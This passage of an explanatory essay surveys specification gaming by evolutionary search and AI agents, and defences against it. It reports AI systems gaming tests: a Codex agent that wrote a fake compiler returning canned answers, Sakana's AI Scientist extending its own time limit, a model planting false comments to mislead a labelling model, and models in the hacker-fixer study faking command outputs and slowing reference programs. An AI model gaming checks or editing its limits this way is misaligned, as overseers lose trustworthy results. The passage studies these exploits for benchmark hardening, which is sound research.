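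One SpecBench run shows why greater skill can make an AI system either more or less likely to exploit its tests. A search program called AIDE directed OpenAI's coding agent Codex to write a compiler for the programming language C. The agent wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also wrote a 2,900-line program that recognised the visible test programs and returned answers prepared in advance with an existing compiler. AIDE selected this second program, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. A more skilled agent might have written a real compiler that passed 98% of the visible tests, and AIDE would then have selected that one.

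*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which exploitation fell as an agent improved. A system called AIDE² repeatedly rewrote the code that directs a research agent while the agent's language model stayed the same. It accepted seven rewrites over eight days. The researchers then tested the agents on kernel tasks that had not been used to select the rewrites. The original agent's results counted as reward hacking in 21 of 38 cases (55%), and the final agent's in 12 of 38 (32%).

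This is counter-evidence, but it is limited. AIDE² kept a rewrite only if it raised scores on hidden tests, which favours agents whose solutions also work beyond the visible tests. One rewrite also added an instruction to prefer robust solutions. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if selection relied on a flawed score. All three studies come from Weco AI, which develops AIDE, so they are not independent of one another.

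### When the optimiser can read the code

Random mutations find exploits by accident, but a language model can sometimes find one directly by reading the code that limits or scores its work. Sakana's AI Scientist, a 2024 system that ran its own machine-learning experiments, had a two-hour limit on each run. When one experiment took too long, the system edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

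General knowledge of programming helps even without access to the scoring code. Novikov recalls FunSearch guessing which functions a library contained from their names. Classic genetic programming usually combines operations from a list that the experimenter supplies, so it can't call any others. Trying names at random would almost never work, because there are about 141 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters.

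Language models can also exploit other language models that evaluate their output. In 2024, Julien Pourcel and colleagues had one model write programming puzzles while another labelled the skills each puzzle required. In a test that started from only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that falsely described its simple programs as requiring advanced skills, and the second model included those skills in its labels. A conventional program would have ignored the comments. The researchers fixed the problem by showing the second model only the code.

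Unlike mutation, a language model can use the same abilities to form some idea of what the experimenter wanted. It can read the specification, aim for the real solution, and follow an instruction to avoid shortcuts. But this affects only the candidates it proposes. If the surrounding search still selects by score alone, it can pick one exploit over many legitimate attempts, as happened with the false compiler.

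Reading the code can also lead an agent to repair a bug. In the AIDE² run, one task's scoring script crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the improved agent added a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues remark that the system repaired the broken evaluation rather than exploiting it. However, the crash could only lower the agent's score, so repairing it was also the way to score higher. A bug that raises the score would be a harder test, because fixing it would lower the agent's score.

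## Can such exploits be prevented, or used to find bugs on purpose?

Researchers can block particular exploits and make others less likely, but they can rarely show that a simulator or test has none left. They can also use evolutionary search as a testing method by rewarding it for finding bugs.

### Patching and running again

The usual response is to watch the best candidates, find the flaw, fix it and rerun the search. This often works. In one GenProg project, the fitness function limited each program's processor time, and the search produced programs that used none because they slept forever. Lehman and colleagues report that better fitness functions or bans on certain behaviours eventually led to proper repairs in all the GenProg cases they describe.

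A patch removes only one shortcut, and selection then favours the next best. Peter Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. The search produced a creature with a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung high into the air. Its score was nearly ten times better than those of the earlier jumpers.

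Charles Ofria had to make several patches to an experiment on digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to study how they coped with harmful mutations at a constant copying speed, so the system tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds still rose because the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them.

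Ofria made the test's inputs random, as in the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying only sometimes. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors. Unlike the earlier patches, this method didn't depend on a single test being representative.

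If a run after a patch produces no new exploit, the search may have missed one. A run of 30,000 candidates would usually miss a bug that only one candidate in a million triggers. A different search may also try things the first did not. The NetHack agent found a loophole that earlier algorithms had missed, and Dharna and colleagues conclude from this that nobody should assume an environment is free of exploits.

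Having people watch the candidates can fail too. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which people judged video clips of a robot claw trying to grasp an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

### Noise and minimal simulations

Another approach is to design the simulator so that exploits don't pay. In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested whether adding random noise helps. From measurements of a real Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across, they built a simulator and evolved neural networks to avoid obstacles or drive towards a lamp. They ran it without noise, with the noise they had measured on the real robot, and with double that amount. They then loaded the networks into the real robot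 and scored how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The table shows the average of five runs, out of 10:

| Noise in the simulator | Obstacle avoidance | Light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The averages are weak evidence, because each comes from only five runs and the experimenters gave the scores themselves. The individual exploits are more convincing. In the simulation without noise, one network circled the room forever by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot never turned through quite the same angle twice, so it left this route and hit obstacles.

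Evolution could also exploit too much noise. One light-seeking network needed strong readings from two sensors to drive straight ahead, but both sensors were only dimly lit when the robot faced the lamp. In the simulator, the doubled noise pushed both readings up often enough to move the robot forward. The real robot jittered from side to side and made little progress.

Noise mainly defeats exploits that need precision, such as the exact sequence of moves behind the Q\*bert record. It would probably not have stopped Feldt's aircraft brake, because changing a force by a few per cent does not bring it below the overflow threshold if it starts far above. Adding realistic noise also requires measuring the robot carefully, and Jakobi and colleagues warn that their approach quickly becomes less practical as a robot's interactions with its surroundings grow more complex.

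Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, proposed modelling much less, because a simulator has to be accurate only about the features that a controller relies on. The designer chooses a "base set" of interactions between the robot and the world, sufficient for the task, and models only those. Everything else in the simulator varies at random from trial to trial, so a controller that relies on it will fail some trials. The base set also varies, by enough to cover errors in the model. Jakobi hypothesised that a controller that reliably scores well under these conditions will work in reality, however crude the simulator.

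A year later, Jakobi, in *Running Across the Reality Gap*, applied such a "minimal simulation" to a robot with eight legs and sixteen motors. It is difficult to predict what happens when legs collide or the robot's belly drags on the ground, but neither happens when the robot walks well. Jakobi therefore made the simulator match reality only for good walking. It calculated the speed of each side of the robot by adding up the movements of the legs on that side, giving less weight to legs higher off the ground. This is wrong, since a leg in the air doesn't push the robot. But controllers scored best in the simulator by lifting every leg that was moving the wrong way, as a real robot must do to walk well. Jakobi reports that the evolved controllers transferred perfectly to the real robot.

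Minimal simulations require the designer to know beforehand what a good solution needs, and the choice of base set limits what the search can find. For example, a minimal simulation of the OSCAR-6 arm might have left out the inertia that let it turn without its main motor. Each candidate also needs enough trials to expose unreliable behaviour, and with too much variation no good controller evolves.

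### Testing in the real world

Testing on physical hardware avoids simulator bugs, but it is slow. Jakobi cites an experiment in which a real Khepera robot took 65 hours to evolve obstacle avoidance over 100 generations. A simulated run in the 1995 study took about 40 minutes, although the runs differed in size.

Physical tests also let candidates exploit anything in the room. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. The target was 25,000 cycles per second. The circuits had ten transistors but no capacitors, which normally set the timing. A computer connected the transistors through programmable switches and tested each candidate as a real circuit. If a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency and k a constant, the score was:

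a + k × (lowest frequency ÷ highest frequency) × (25,000 − |25,000 − f|)

The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket is largest when the circuit hits the target. The score rewarded strong output even if it was just noise, because transistors are very unlikely to start oscillating by chance and the search needed something to build on. At 60 cycles per second or below, only strength counted, so circuits couldn't earn frequency points from the 50-cycle hum of British mains electricity.

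Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But an oscilloscope showed that some high-scoring circuits had a weak output whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. The experimenters had guarded against a different stray signal, but these circuits seem to have been amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial. The harness sampled each output for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the signals were steady enough over that time to score well.

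Other circuits stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope, which had been providing a path to earth. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

Bird and Layzell valued the radio as a new kind of sensor, which a simulator could have produced only if a programmer had thought to include radio waves. But it failed as an oscillator because the scoring was flawed; the hardware worked normally. A longer sampling period or a second test in another room would probably have exposed the flaw. Changing the location of the test would serve much the same purpose as varying the irrelevant features of a simulator.

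### Rewarding the search for finding bugs

After the brake experiment, Feldt proposed using evolution to test software deliberately. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers later recognised this work as an important early contribution to search-based software engineering, which uses search algorithms for tasks such as generating tests.

To find bugs on purpose, a tester would mainly change the fitness function. Selection probably didn't lead Feldt's programs towards the overflow, but it could if programs scored higher for making the simulator calculate larger forces.

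Crashes are convenient to search for in this way because a tester can recognise one without specifying what the program should have done. Wrong answers are harder to spot because someone must first work out the right one.

Tests that score AI systems need similar scrutiny. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* describes robust-kbench, a stricter set of kernel tests that Sakana AI built after the AI CUDA Engineer incident. KernelBench tests each task with a single input configuration, so a kernel can pass by relying on that configuration. Sakana's system averaged a speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times after the team excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had passed with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. The two averages cover different sets of tasks, so their difference doesn't show exactly how much the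 exploits contributed.

The new tests vary the inputs and starting values, and time each kernel in several ways. They cover both the forward pass, which produces a neural network's output, and the backward pass, which the network uses to learn. On these tests, the best forward-pass speedups were about 2.5 times. Some kernels still lost performance on input sizes that the search hadn't used, so stricter correctness tests did not stop the search from tailoring kernels to the sizes it used to measure speed.

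### One model attacks and another repairs

Tightening tests by hand, as Sakana's team did, takes expert knowledge of the possible exploits. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), Zhong, Segal and colleagues automated this work for verifiers, the programs that decide whether a submitted solution counts as correct.

They first audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which AI agents work through a computer's command line. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 the task descriptions and told them to pass the tasks without solving them. The models could not see the verifiers' code but still hacked 323 tasks (16%). One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. An agent passed by replacing the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the three expected values.

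A language model judged which of the successful runs were hacks. The researchers checked the first 49 hacked tasks by hand and found no false positives. Because they had told the models to cheat, the 16% is the share of tasks these models could hack, not how often agents cheat unprompted. Stronger attackers might hack more tasks.

The repair method uses three AI agents:

1. A hacker gets up to three attempts to pass the verifier without solving the task.
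2. If it succeeds, a fixer edits a copy of the verifier to block the exploit.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the loop keeps the patch. Otherwise, it discards the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The loop repeats until the hacker fails or ten rounds have run, not counting rounds spent importing patches. Fixers working on different tasks share their patches, and the hacker can read the verifier's code, which can help it find exploits. KernelBench calculates speedup by dividing the reference program's running time by the submission's. On one task, a hacker that had read the code slowed down the reference program and obtained a reported speedup of 93,862 times. In 49 attempts without access to the code, no hacker found this trick.

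Gemini 3 Flash served as both hacker and fixer. Zhong and colleagues then tested the repaired verifiers with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not see the code. It tried exploits that other people had published, devised its own, and attempted the tasks honestly. The table shows how often it passed:

| Attempt | KernelBench: original | After the loop | After an extra repair | Terminal Bench: original | After the loop |
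|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published exploits | 62% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Its own exploits | 76% | 0% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest solutions | 98% | 0% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench loop blocked every attack, but its final verifier also rejected every legitimate solution. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. The reference didn't use PyTorch's standard function for loading custom kernels, so a patch could disable that function without failing the check. In round 11, a fixer tested its verifier on a kernel that used the function, discovered the problem and corrected it, but later rounds imported the faulty patch again from other tasks.

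The extra repair removed two overly strict checks after a fixer saw an honest kernel that had failed. Attacks on the final verifier still failed. But when the researchers made the same changes to the verifier from round 5, 61% of Gemini's own exploits succeeded, up from none, because the two checks had been blocking attacks that other patches stopped only later.

Terminal Bench is a more varied benchmark of command-line tasks, and the loop used a real solver on 77 of them. Honest solutions still became less likely to pass, because one success by the solver shows only that the verifier accepts some solution. In a task about repairing a statistical model, the fixer added a test that blocked fake results but also rejected legitimate changes to the model's objective. The success rate of the most successful published exploit, a background program that overwrites the test script when it appears,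 fell only from 87% to 73%. One task required the agent to erase a file securely, but the verifier couldn't distinguish this from ordinary deletion, so no patch to the verifier could fix the problem.

Some exploits may have remained despite the 0% success rate on KernelBench. The researchers generated the attacks once, for a single task, and scored the same submissions against each version of the verifier. The loop's own hacker, which could read the code for most of the run, was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds, although the measured success rate had been zero since round 8.

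### When nobody notices

Lehman and colleagues argue that exploits can advance research by revealing faults that would otherwise remain hidden. But if no one notices the exploit, the experiment produces a false result and the bug stays in the software.

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune came close to such a result when they evolved neural networks to learn which foods were poisonous. The networks scored well even though they had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by reversing its last response. The researchers investigated, then randomised the order. If the networks had looked more elaborate, their scores could have been mistaken for evidence that learning had evolved.

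Researchers tend to check absurd results, as with Feldt's near-perfect brakes, but a modest improvement looks like progress. An average speedup of 3.13 times or a robot that moves 10% faster is believable. The bugs that researchers discover by accident are therefore probably the more spectacular ones. Deliberate testing has an advantage because it produces a list of suspected faults to examine, whereas an ordinary experiment produces a good score that the researchers were hoping for.

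Retesting the winner under different conditions can expose an exploit. Sims's twitching swimmers, for example, would probably have slowed down in a simulation with a much shorter time step. Running such a simulation for every candidate in every generation would take too much computation, but the winner needs only one extra test. The check would still miss any fault that both versions of the simulator shared.
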